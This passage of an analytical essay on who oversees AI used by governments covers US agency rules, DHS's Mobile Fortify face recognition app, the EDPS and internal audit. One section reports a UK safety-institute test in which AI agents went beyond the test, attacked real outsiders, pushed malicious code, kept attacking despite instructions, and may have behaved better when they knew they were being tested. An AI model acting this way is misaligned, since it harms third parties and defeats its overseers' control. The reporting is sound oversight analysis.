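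- Let users and the public comment, where appropriate.

An agency that buys its software may be unable to see the code or the training data. It still has to test the software, either by querying it and studying the answers or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back.

In the impact assessment, the agency describes the purpose of the AI, the quality of the data, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, and the costs. It also sets dates for reassessment. M-25-21 then requires an "independent review" by someone "within the agency" who was not involved in developing the AI. It sets no other test of independence, so the reviewer may report to the same manager as the people who want the software, and has none of the protection against dismissal that EU law gives a data protection officer.

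The reviewer looks for concerns or gaps in the assessment. The agency must keep any comments on file and show them to the official who decides whether to accept the risk, but that official can accept it despite the comments.

The Office of Management and Budget wants agencies to give this decision to trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level", and encourages them to pick people who are accountable for the mission the AI serves. In the benefits agency, that could be the head of the anti-fraud programme. This has some merit, because she will get the blame if the software doesn't work. But she probably also gets credit for the amount of fraud her programme catches, while honest claimants suffer most of the harm from a false accusation.

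An agency can avoid the minimum practices for a high-impact use in two ways, one of which is a waiver from its Chief AI Officer. The officer can waive one or more practices if following them would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must make this decision personally, base it on a written risk assessment, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary.

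The agency can also call the project a pilot, which is exempt from the minimum practices if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it. People should be able to opt out when possible, and the agency should still apply the practices where practicable. M-25-21 sets no maximum size or length for a pilot.

Agencies had 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to document that they were following the minimum practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency must "safely discontinue" it. OMB can ask for evidence, but no outsider has to certify that the agency complied. So OMB sets the standard, but the agency does its own testing, certification and monitoring, and decides whether a use must stop.

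OMB isn't a disinterested supervisor either. It answers to the same president as the agencies, and in the memo it tells them to adopt AI faster.

### The Chief AI Officer's two tasks

Every agency must have a Chief AI Officer. The White House's fact sheet on the new policy, *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*, redefined these officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy". Under M-25-21, they promote AI across the agency and advise its head on AI spending. They also set up the independent reviews, oversee compliance with the risk rules, certify pilots and grant waivers.

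To reconcile the two tasks, the fact sheet directs the officers to promote AI where the risk is lower and reduce risks where the impact is higher. But the Chief AI Officer sets up the process for classifying uses of AI and can revisit each classification. This arrangement would work better if someone else decided which uses belonged in which group.

The officer's success in promoting AI is also easier to measure than their success in preventing harm. Agencies must publish a strategy for removing barriers to AI, and the White House wants them to assess their progress in adopting it. M-25-21 has no equivalent measure for harm prevented or bad systems rejected. At the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the Chief AI Officer runs the yearly inventory of AI uses to assess the department's progress on priorities that include "accelerating AI innovation". Outsiders use the same inventory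 to look for missing safeguards.

Giving both tasks to one person has advantages. The Chief AI Officer knows the systems and has regular access to the agency's leaders, so their warnings are hard to ignore. A separate risk officer with no budget and no say in purchases might get less done. Large agencies must also have an AI governance board, chaired by the deputy head, with members from the legal, privacy and civil rights offices. But the Chief AI Officer is its vice-chair, and M-25-21 doesn't give the board a vote on each high-impact use. The EU's Court of Justice would almost certainly not let a data protection officer hold a post like this, because the Chief AI Officer helps decide what AI the agency uses and how.

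### Homeland Security's inventories

Some of the results are public, because agencies must post an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) posted one in late January 2026. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) counted 51 active uses that the department called high-impact, 108 that it didn't, and 46 that it marked as presumed high-impact "but determined not". The department had therefore set aside the presumption for almost as many uses as were subject to the safeguards.

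Many of the 46 belonged to the department's two immigration enforcement agencies, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). According to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026), CBP and ICE accounted for more than half of the department's AI uses, and ICE's total had nearly doubled in a year.

The usual justification was that the tool only supports a decision and isn't the principal basis for it. One example is ELITE, a tool from the data company Palantir that helps deportation officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS reasons that ELITE outputs only address data in a standard format, and that this data is not a principal basis for any significant action. That is a defensible reading of the definition, because an address doesn't determine whether an officer should arrest someone, but officers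 may go to the wrong family's home if the address is wrong.

DHS interpreted its categories narrowly under the rules that preceded M-25-21. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that in 2024 DHS first classified 33% of its AI uses as affecting safety or rights, then downgraded several immigration tools and ended up with about 20%.

In July 2026 the department posted an update, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared with the January version. DHS had filled in most of the missing information about safeguards for high-impact uses, more than three months after the deadline. The department may have had the safeguards in place by April and been slow to publish them, or it may have kept using tools that it should have switched off. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT),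 an advocacy group, asked what had happened in those months, but the inventory doesn't include that information.

DHS also changed the status of several tools:

| Tool | Change in July 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| CBP's mobile identity service for travellers | No longer high-impact; safeguard entries deleted | None |
| Visa database with face recognition | No longer high-impact | Works as a search function and isn't a principal basis for decisions |
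| ICE's licence plate reader | Moved back to a pilot; safeguard entries deleted | None |
| Airport security's "Answer Engine" screening tool | Now high-impact | None |

The licence plate reader is the most troubling of these. It had been in operation since September 2025, and in January its safeguard entries were all marked "in-progress". Moving it back to a pilot exempted it from most of the requirements it had apparently not yet met. ICE may actually have cut the tool back to a small trial, but it published nothing to show that.

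CBP, by contrast, deleted its earlier descriptions of safeguards. Tom Bowman, also of CDT, complained to FedScoop that when DHS decides a system is less risky, "the file gets thinner". An outsider disputing a downgrade most needs to know why the agency made it and what the agency knew about the tool beforehand.

The July inventory showed that ICE had been using AI translation in immigration interviews since June 2025, although the January version had listed the tool as not yet deployed. The Answer Engine went live in June 2026, and DHS marked the tool's appeals process "not applicable". Bowman objected that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

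The update also contains some evidence that agencies do drop high-impact tools. ICE retired Hurricane Score, which it had used since 2019 to rate how likely people were to abscond while their immigration cases were pending. It also retired a résumé screener that it had begun using in January 2026, before completing the tests and impact assessment. The April deadline may have prompted these decisions, but an outside expert guessed that Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE much, and agencies drop software for many reasons.

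DHS deserves some credit for updating its inventory during the year. If an agency publishes only once a year, a mistake or a missing safeguard can stay hidden for much longer.

### The FBI's backlog

The FBI set up its own AI Ethics Council in 2021. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes how the council works. Once a project moves beyond research, the team behind it submits a form stating the project's purpose, benefits, risks and monitoring plans. The council meets the team and then votes. If a majority thinks the project doesn't meet the ethical requirements, the team must revise its plan or drop the project.

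The council is a stronger check than the single reviewer in M-25-21 because it can refuse approval. But it is still internal, and at the time of the audit the FBI's Chief AI Officer also headed the bureau's Science and Technology Branch.

In 2024 the council paused its reviews because of new White House rules and others it expected soon. ID Tech's *Audit Flags Transparency Issues, Bureaucratic Delays in FBI’s Facial Recognition* reports that by July the average wait had reached 173 days, up from 40 before the pause, and that some projects had waited more than 300 days. Biometric Update's *FBI, DEA deployment of AI raises privacy, civil rights concerns* reports that the average of about 170 days was for projects still awaiting a decision, so their final waits would be longer and the comparison may understate the delay.

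The delay came mostly from uncertainty about what the council was supposed to enforce. Its reviews had taken 40 days on average while the rules were stable, so the delay does not prove that internal review slows everything down, as critics might claim.

The inspector general listed the possible backlog as a "barrier" to adopting AI, along with low pay for technical staff and old computer systems. The inspector general also told the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) that its intelligence office should explore AI more actively. An inspector general is normally one of the more independent watchdogs inside a department, but Congress had ordered this audit partly to find out what was holding back "accelerated adoption", which is a question someone promoting AI would ask.

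The audit also found that vendors may build AI into their products without telling the buyer, so FBI staff could be using AI that the ethics council doesn't know about. The council can't close this gap by itself. To be certain whether a product contains AI, the FBI would need a full list of its components, which few vendors supply.

The FBI's list of AI uses grew from 19 in 2024 to 50 in 2025. Nine were high-impact and already in use, according to Biometric Update's *FBI’s AI, biometrics boom is accelerating, but paperwork isn’t keeping up*. It cites an outside analysis that found the FBI had not completed the required safeguards for any of the nine as the April 2026 deadline approached. The FBI still had some time left, so this doesn't prove it missed the deadline.

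It is hard to tell how the rest of the government did, because there seems to be no public count of the high-impact uses that agencies stopped on April 3 or kept running without the safeguards. The Department of the Interior's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Case Inventory* reports no high-impact uses, so the department would have had nothing to stop. That may well be correct, but the department made the classification itself. Adding up the inventories wouldn't necessarily give a reliable total either. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that most agencies' inventories were incomplete or inaccurate.

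### Mobile Fortify

Mobile Fortify, the face recognition app that CBP developed and ICE officers use on the street, shows how these rules apply to a tool that an agency badly wants. The evidence comes partly from government documents and partly from press reports about internal records that the public can't examine.

The first document is a privacy threshold analysis, a form DHS uses to decide whether a new system needs a fuller privacy review. The public has it only because the news site 404 Media obtained it through a records request, according to the site's article *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*. Biometric Update dates the document to February 2025, but a letter from the privacy group EPIC cites a version dated May 12.

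According to the form, when an officer scans someone, the phone sends a photograph to CBP, which compares it with its own collection. If there is no match, the officer can use the phone's camera to take fingerprints and search a second database. The person can't refuse. DHS keeps the pictures for 15 years, even if nothing matches and even if the person is a US citizen.

Biometric Update's *ICE’s use of CBP biometric surveillance app built on paper thin oversight* reports that the privacy officers thought the app needed a privacy impact assessment and a public notice describing the records it keeps. They then accepted existing documents as enough, so ICE published neither a new notice nor a separate assessment.

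One document they relied on, the 2019 assessment of an ICE database, covers taking biometrics from people whom ICE is investigating or trying to deport. But ICE emailed its deportation staff to tell them to use Mobile Fortify on people "whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in immigration policy. Reusing an assessment is reasonable when a new tool does much the same thing as the old one, but the 2019 assessment didn't cover the main new risk, which was that officers could scan strangers.

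EPIC's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit that July, alleges that DHS also rescinded its 2023 directive on face recognition between February 14 and 19, 2025. The directive prohibited "indiscriminate, or wide-scale monitoring" and enforcement based solely on a face match. About a week later, DHS marked its privacy policy for mobile apps as "archived", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes privacy policy for mobile applications from website*, which summarises the complaint.

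Archived web pages support the claim that the directive disappeared from the DHS website. The claim that DHS formally cancelled it is partly inferred from how agents have behaved since. In November 2025, EPIC and its allies asked the department's chief privacy officer whether the directive was still in force.

Officers began using the app in May 2025. The department's January 2026 inventory listed it as high-impact and in use, but ICE was still working on the AI impact assessment. FedScoop noted that ICE had not finished its monitoring plans, set up a suitable fail-safe or created a way for people to appeal. MeriTalk reported that the independent evaluation was unfinished and that DHS was still working on training for officers using the app.

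It is not clear whether this broke the rules. M-25-21 requires an impact assessment "before deploying" a high-impact use, but it gave agencies a year to document the minimum practices. DHS could argue that this grace period covered Mobile Fortify. A grace period makes sense for a tool that was already in use when OMB issued the memo, since switching it off at once could be disruptive, but it makes less sense for an app that ICE launched the following month and could have assessed first.

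The missing safeguards mattered in practice. 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a CBP official's testimony that the app returned two different names for a detained woman, both wrong. One case can't establish an error rate. But ICE has said that the app's results are a "definitive" determination of immigration status, and an officer who believes that may disregard a genuine birth certificate. CBP itself checks identity documents when a face match has a problem, according to EPIC.

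It is harder to establish what happened inside the privacy offices. In February 2026, WIRED reported that officials had approved Mobile Fortify after DHS dismantled its central privacy reviews and removed department-wide limits on face recognition. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED based its report on records it had seen. If the report is accurate, privacy officers at the two agencies that wanted the app decided whether to approve it, without a strong check from headquarters.

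In a second report, published in March, WIRED said that the DHS Privacy Office ordered staff on December 3, 2025, about a month after 404 Media published its story, to label all future threshold analyses as drafts so that the department could refuse to release them. DHS then reportedly removed several career CBP officials who worked on privacy and public records after they questioned whether such orders were legal. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project cites internal communications as the source for the order.

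These serious claims so far rest on WIRED's reporting alone. An EPIC lawyer said in EPIC's *DHS Ousts CBP Privacy Officers Who Questioned ‘Illegal’ Orders* (2026) that the officials were right to protest, because the law calls for narrow redactions, not wholesale secrecy. The reported order resembles Australia's Robodebt affair, in which a department left unwelcome legal advice in draft. If the removals happened as WIRED described, they show how little protection American privacy officers have.

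The department has said little in its own defence. In October 2025 it told 404 Media that it was "not going to confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", though CBP confirmed that agents were using the app. DHS states in its inventory that the AI helps identify people faster and more efficiently, and that this supports immigration enforcement, authorised investigations and the protection of victims. Its privacy officers formally hold that existing assessments cover the app.

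Police have good reasons to keep some methods secret, since a detailed account of a tool can help people evade it. But those reasons don't justify concealing whether anyone tested the app, who signed the approval, or how a person can correct a false match.

ICE has since used the same approach for a version of the app for local police who help with immigration enforcement. Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement* reports that the threshold analysis again stated that the system required an impact assessment and again relied on older assessments. ICE's privacy office marked the analysis "sufficient currently" and let it stand for three years unless the collection or use of personal data changes. More than 1,000 state and local agencies could eventually get the app.

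### What outsiders could do

Inspectors general can investigate their own departments and publish what they find, but they can only recommend changes. In September 2024, the DHS inspector general reported that ICE had failed to apply required security settings to about 73% of its mobile devices, according to Biometric Update's *New ICE mobile app pushes biometric policing onto American streets*. The warning was useful because ICE was about to put a face recognition app on its officers' phones.

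The GAO is further removed from the agencies because it works for Congress. The government took steps to improve the AI inventories in 2024, partly in response to the GAO's 2023 criticism. But the GAO can't make an agency stop using a system either.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would have been the most natural body to examine Mobile Fortify. Congress created it after September 11, 2001, to review programmes like this. Biometric Update describes the board as "virtually incapacitated" in President Trump's second term, because it has lost most of its members and much of its authority. Oversight by a separate institution is of little use if the government being overseen can leave that institution without members.

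Nine Democratic senators wrote to ICE's acting director in September 2025, urging the agency to stop using the Mobile Fortify app and asking about its policies. ICE was still using the app in January 2026. The letter had no legal force, though Congress as a whole could ban the app, refuse to fund it or demand documents. A general law that Congress had already passed had more effect than the letter. It requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI, which is how the public learned that ICE was using Mobile Fortify without a finished impact assessment.

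The courts can order an agency to stop, but M-25-21 gives people little basis for a lawsuit. The Office of Management and Budget wrote in the memo that the document "does not create rights or obligations for the public". A woman whom the app misidentifies therefore probably can't sue ICE for skipping a step in the memo. She would have to find another law that ICE broke.

EPIC and three individuals sued DHS, ICE and CBP in a federal court in California on July 24, 2026. They rely on the Constitution's protection of free speech, the Privacy Act of 1974 and the general law that governs agency decisions. The three individuals had watched immigration agents at work, and one of them, Nicole Cleland, says a Border Patrol agent told her he had "facial recognition". The complaint alleges that DHS secretly adopted a policy of recording protesters and observers, and retaliated against some by cancelling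 their fast-track status at airports.

The Privacy Act bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their free speech rights, except when the records are part of legitimate law enforcement work. DHS will presumably argue that the exception applies. The plaintiffs' claims are only allegations so far, and they concern the recording of protesters more than the approval of one app. Even if the plaintiffs win, the same threshold analysis might still allow ICE to scan other people in the street.

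## Who checks AI run by a regulator or a safety institute?

If an EU agency used a face recognition app like Mobile Fortify, an outside supervisor could order it to stop. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees AI in about 80 EU institutions and agencies, including the police agency Europol and the border agency Frontex. But the EDPS has so many roles that it will sometimes have to check its own work.

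### Four roles in one office

In March 2026, Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, listed its roles to members of the European Parliament. It is a notified body and assesses certain biometric systems before EU institutions use them. It is also the market surveillance authority for AI the institutions already use, and can inspect premises unannounced, withdraw a system or impose a fine. It has been the institutions' privacy regulator for two decades, and as an EU body it must comply with the AI Act itself.

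The first two roles are the hardest to combine because the EDPS may have to find fault with a system it approved. Suppose a man complains that a face recognition system the EDPS certified for Europol keeps wrongly matching him to a suspect. The EDPS could blame a later change to the system or the way officers use it. That explanation might be correct, but the EDPS would have a reason to prefer it, and its staff might not notice their own bias.

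This conflict will affect only a small share of the systems that the EDPS polices, because the EDPS will certify few of them. *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration*, the EDPS's plan for 2026 and 2027 (known as the Compass), describes a voluntary survey that found more than 100 AI systems in use or under development. The high-risk ones were concentrated in recruitment and in policing, migration and justice. Institutions certify their own recruitment tools and may certify some biometric systems too. The systems that the EDPS does certify may still include some of the most intrusive.

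The EDPS advises EU institutions through a network of AI contacts and its pilot sandbox, which could create a similar conflict on a larger scale. If an agency follows that advice and still builds an unfair recruitment tool, the EDPS will find it awkward to fine the agency. The advice is still worth having, because a small agency may employ nobody who understands the Act. The EDPS justifies its cooperative approach partly by saying that it supervises bodies that serve the public, not companies seeking profit. That is a weak reason, since the departments behind Robodebt also served the public.

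The EDPS has so far enforced the Act gently. Before the Act's bans on the most harmful AI practices took effect in February 2025, it asked the institutions to check whether they were using any prohibited practices, stop any they found, and report back. None reported any, and Wiewiórowski told Parliament he was pleased. There may have been nothing to report, but the institutions were assessing themselves.

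The EDPS's privacy role causes a different problem, because its privacy staff will sometimes request documents from its AI staff. Under the Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the market surveillance authority for information about high-risk systems. The EDPS has identified three such bodies for the EU institutions: the European Ombudsman, the authority that oversees European political parties, and itself as privacy regulator. If the privacy and AI staff share everything, confidential material may reach people who have no right to it, but if they share too little, they may give an agency contradictory orders.

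If the European Data Protection Supervisor's (EDPS) own AI went wrong, the EDPS would have to investigate itself under both the AI Act and privacy law. The Act exempts the EU's Court of Justice from EDPS supervision when it acts as a court, but makes no exception for the EDPS.

### What the EDPS has done and what it has promised

The EDPS acknowledges in the Compass that being both notified body and market surveillance authority "poses additional challenges". By March 2026 it had completed some of its safeguards and only planned others:

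| Safeguard | Status in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| An AI unit separate from the data protection staff | Done; set up in October 2024 |
| A list of bodies that protect fundamental rights | Done |
| Separation between certifying systems and policing them | Promised, "when required" |
| Procedures for complaints and fines | Promised |
| A procedure for appeals against certification decisions | Promised |
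| New rules of procedure for the AI and privacy roles | Under consideration |

In its annual report for 2025, the EDPS (2026) says it prioritised a "strict 'functional separation'" between its AI work and its data protection work. The AI unit is responsible for putting all the EDPS's powers under the Act into practice, including certifying systems and later inspecting them, so this doesn't separate the people who will do those two jobs. The EDPS doesn't explain what would make it "required" to separate them.

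The EDPS could bar anyone who certified a system from inspecting it later, much as the Wisconsin medical board kept its investigators away from its judges. It has time to do this, because the rules for high-risk biometric systems don't apply until December 2027, but the change would be easiest now, before it has any certificates to defend. The office would lose some expertise, because it has few AI specialists and would have to keep some of them away from the systems they know best. The certifiers and inspectors would also still answer to the same supervisor.

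### Who could review the EDPS?

An institution can challenge an EDPS decision in the EU courts, and the EDPS already defends its decisions there. But these challenges are a better check on decisions that are too strict than on those that are too lenient. An agency that the EDPS refuses to certify has lawyers and a clear reason to sue. Someone misidentified by a certified system may not know that the EDPS certified it, and could have trouble persuading the court that the certificate affected them directly enough for them to challenge it.

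The European Ombudsman investigates maladministration in EU bodies and can ask the EDPS for information about high-risk systems, but it can only recommend changes. The European Court of Auditors examines how EU bodies spend money. It could check whether the EDPS uses its AI budget well, but it is not an obvious choice for retesting a face recognition system.

Private notified bodies have another check, because a national authority must approve them before they can carry out assessments. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), each member state must designate at least one such notifying authority and a market surveillance authority, which have distinct roles. The Act gave the EDPS its role as notified body, so the EDPS apparently didn't have to demonstrate its competence to anyone.

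None of these reviewers would routinely repeat a sample of the EDPS's assessments, as the back-checkers in Gujarat did with pollution readings. A national authority could do this. The EDPS already plans to exchange methods with other notified bodies, and it sits on a committee with the national market surveillance authorities. If another authority reassessed one in five of the systems the EDPS certified, the EDPS's staff would have a reason, independent of their own supervisor, to be careful.

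### The Commission enforces the rules and uses AI

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, such as those behind popular chatbots. The Commission also uses AI in its own work. If the AI Office supervised that use, one part of the Commission would be judging another.

The EDPS therefore insists that its independence extends "in particular" to supervising the Commission's AI. That independence became a more pressing issue when the Commission proposed giving the AI Office power over some systems that companies build on their own models. The EDPB and EDPS welcomed a statement in the proposal's preamble that this power would not cover systems used by EU institutions. Courts use a preamble to interpret a law, but it isn't binding by itself. The two bodies wanted the exclusion in the law's binding articles too, for legal certainty and "independence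 of the supervision".

The EDPS has shown that it will confront the Commission. In March 2024 it found that the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 broke EU privacy rules, and it ordered changes. The Commission challenged the decision in court, and the EDPS later concluded that the Commission had fixed the problems.

Some conflicts remain even with the EDPS supervising the Commission. When the EDPS gives guidance on the Act, it has to take the Commission's guidance into account where appropriate, so the Commission has some influence over the standard for judging its own systems. If the Commission's staff rely on a company's model, the AI Office may have to enforce the law against a supplier that its colleagues need. The EDPS can tell the Commission to stop using a chatbot built on the model, but the AI Office supervises the model itself.

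### A British safety test reaches the real world

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of Britain's science department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It usually assesses other people's systems, but in July 2026 it ran a test that affected outsiders.

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which AI agents, using seven models, tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents left the simulation and acted 19 times against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. A maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

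The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't break out of a sealed test environment. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure everything the models could do. The institute was therefore both the operator and the evaluator.

The unsanctioned activity began on July 25. On July 28 the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute published its account a week later, after telling GitHub, the site that hosted the project. It admitted several mistakes of its own:

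- It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.
- Nobody had built monitoring to watch the runs as they happened.
- Some of the task instructions were wrong, and led the agent to think that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended task.
- It had not told the agents to leave the open internet or outsiders alone.

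This list is frank for an institution investigating itself. The institute also looked for cases it might have missed. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests.

In its report, the institute judged itself less harshly than an outsider might have. It described the behaviour as exactly what it exists to uncover "in a controlled evaluation", although the agents had been acting on the live internet for up to three days before anyone noticed. The software developer Simon Willison wrote more bluntly that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies" (Willison, 2026).

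Independent experts disagreed about how serious the lapse was. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called the experiment "good science and reasonable practice", though he thought purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher, saying, "You just don't test without monitoring."

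### Two inquiries by two interested parties

On October 23, 2026, the institute and Anthropic each published an inquiry into why Mythos 5 had behaved this way. The institute had designed and run the test, and Anthropic had trained the model and let the institute use it without the usual filters. Each could therefore reduce its share of the blame by pointing to the other's.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) presents the institute's findings. The researchers replayed the incident in a simulation and changed what the model knew. Even after they added 16 pieces of information indicating the maintainer was a real person outside the test, Mythos 5 continued its attack in every run they observed. When they asked it directly, it usually said attacking would cause harm and was out of scope. They then added a section to its notes telling it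 not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

These results suggest that clearer instructions might not have prevented the incident, a conclusion that favors the institute. They are still fairly convincing, since other researchers with access to the model could repeat the experiment. But Järviniemi and colleagues set out to study only the model's part in the incident. The institute wrote about its own security failings separately, in the incident report and in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (UK AISI, 2026). Readers have to work out for themselves how much the model and the security failings each contributed.

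Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) points out in its first paragraph that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and no longer does so as standard practice. Anthropic also discloses that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs, a much less flattering figure than 10 out of 122. Anthropic did not excuse the model either; Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company considered its behaviour severe.

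XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two inquiries differ over why newer Claude models behaved better. The models could have been trained better, or they could have been more aware of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think awareness may partly explain the good results of one newer model, Opus 5.5. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the training explanation, because customers want a model that behaves well when nobody is testing it.

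It is also unclear what the agent was told about using the internet. The institute reported that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid the open internet. But according to CTech, OpenAI said its model's two actions used the internet in ways that the test instructions explicitly prohibited. Both statements could be true if different runs had different instructions. The answer affects how much blame the institute deserves, and an outside investigator with the full records could probably find it quickly.

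The institute and Anthropic each describe the other's inquiry as independent. However, Järviniemi and colleagues say that the two groups worked closely and discussed their findings. They also agreed on which researchers could see the unredacted transcripts. The cooperation made sense because the institute had the records of the test and Anthropic knew how it had trained the model. But investigators who discuss their findings are more likely to make the same mistake, and both the institute and Anthropic had helped create the conditions for the incident.

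METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, is supposed to provide outside review. It has argued that independent researchers should lead or review investigations of serious AI incidents, and should be able to run the models involved and examine their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. UK AISI announced in August that it intended to work with METR on a review, and in October it was sharing transcripts and access. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's list of its posts, included no completed review as of October 26. A separate agreement gave METR eight weeks and wide access to investigate other incidents at Anthropic, but Anthropic's post about that agreement did not include the British incident.

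### The company sets terms for its tester

The institute can't make a company hand over a model before release, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it evaluates. After the July incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models. It then asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to blocking internet access by default, checking that each task is solvable, telling the model what is off limits, and monitoring every run live (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). If a test needs the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably stop a run that goes wrong.

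These sensible precautions address most of the mistakes the institute admitted. They also give the company being assessed a say in how its assessor works. A company could use similar terms to keep a tester away from an embarrassing weakness, though there is no evidence that Anthropic has done so.

In September, Anthropic declined to let the institute test its next model, Mythos 5.1, before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that the decision caused concern inside the British government. Anthropic's reason isn't public and may be unrelated to the July incident. The institute had access to Mythos 5.1 by October, when Järviniemi and colleagues included it in their experiments, but that was too late to influence the release.

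The institute has meanwhile made its own tests safer. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and resumed most testing around the start of October. For some tests it now simulates the whole internet. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute tested an OpenAI model this way before release, without any risk to outsiders.

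But simulated tests can be less informative. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of part of their study because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. An evaluator may therefore have to choose between learning less about a model and exposing strangers to some risk. In July the institute made that choice alone, and the maintainer who had to reject the malicious code had no say.

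## What can internal audit do that other internal checks cannot?

After its test agents attacked strangers in July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute investigated its own security failings. Many large companies have a permanent unit for such inquiries, called internal audit, which reviews how well the organisation controls its risks. Because internal audit reports to the board and not to the managers it reviews, it can tell the board when other internal checks have failed, including those the chief executive set up.

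### Three lines in one bank

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, publishes a Three Lines Model that describes who should check what. Suppose a bank builds an AI model that decides which small businesses get loans.

The first line is the lending team and its engineers, who build and use the model. They are responsible for its risks as well as its profits, so if the model lends to businesses that can't repay, they have to fix it.

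The second line is the bank's risk and compliance staff, who advise the lending team, monitor it and challenge its decisions. They might notice that the model was trained on data from years of low interest rates, and ask how it would perform if rates doubled.

Internal audit is the third line. It might take the 20 models the bank launched last year and check whether the risk staff had finished testing each one before launch, but it usually wouldn't test the loan model again. If six of the 20 went live early because a senior manager was in a hurry, the board needs to know, and the risk staff may be reluctant to say so.

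Schuett (2022) explains in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* that the first two lines are both part of management. The board hears from them mostly through executives whose performance is in question. Schuett recommends that the chief risk officer also report to a board committee. That helps, but a chief risk officer who designed the bank's testing rules is badly placed to tell the board that those rules don't work. Internal auditors take no part in designing such rules so that they can assess them impartially.

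The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, which Schuett cites, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The IIA published a revised version on July 8, 2026. According to *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026), the revision keeps the three lines and still bars internal audit from taking on management's decisions.

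### Who hires and pays the head of audit

A direct line to the board is of little use if the chief executive can fire whoever uses it. The IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) therefore divide control over the head of internal audit, known as the chief audit executive, between the board and management:

| Matter | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | The board authorises both; management gives its views |
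| Pay and performance review | Management, with input from the board |
| Audit plan and budget | The board approves them |
| Access to records, staff and premises | Unrestricted, as far as the audit work requires; the board and management must make this possible |
| Private meetings with the board | The board must hold them periodically, and should do so at least once a year |

Pay is the weak point in the audit chief's independence, because managers who set it still control part of b, the gain from a lenient report in the incentive model used earlier. They may also control daily working conditions, since most audit chiefs also report to someone in management on administrative matters. The IIA recommends that this person be the chief executive. It warns, for example, against having an audit chief report to the finance director while auditing that director's treasury department.

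Practice seems to follow the rules on reporting to the board. *Internal Audit Function* (Morrison, 2026) describes a survey of 373 audit chiefs, mostly in the United States. Most reported directly to the board, usually to its audit committee, but their administrative bosses varied considerably.

The standards also cover audit chiefs who temporarily run another department. If the bank's audit chief fills in as head of compliance for six months, an independent outsider must review compliance during that time and for the next 12 months. A rule about the jobs auditors hope to get next is harder to write. Some companies use internal audit to train future managers, and an auditor who hopes to join the lending team next year has a reason to go easy on it now.

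These protections have two large gaps. First, although the IIA calls the rules in the table "essential conditions", the audit chief, the board and management can agree to drop one if they document their reasons and what will replace it. Second, an audit chief who disagrees can record the objection and conclude that the department doesn't meet the standards, which embarrasses the company but doesn't force it to act.

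The other gap affects government. If an organisation has no board or similar body, the standards allow "board" to mean the head of the organisation. In an agency run by a single official, internal audit could then report to the person who wants the AI system. US inspectors general are in a stronger position because they also report to Congress.

### Effective challenge

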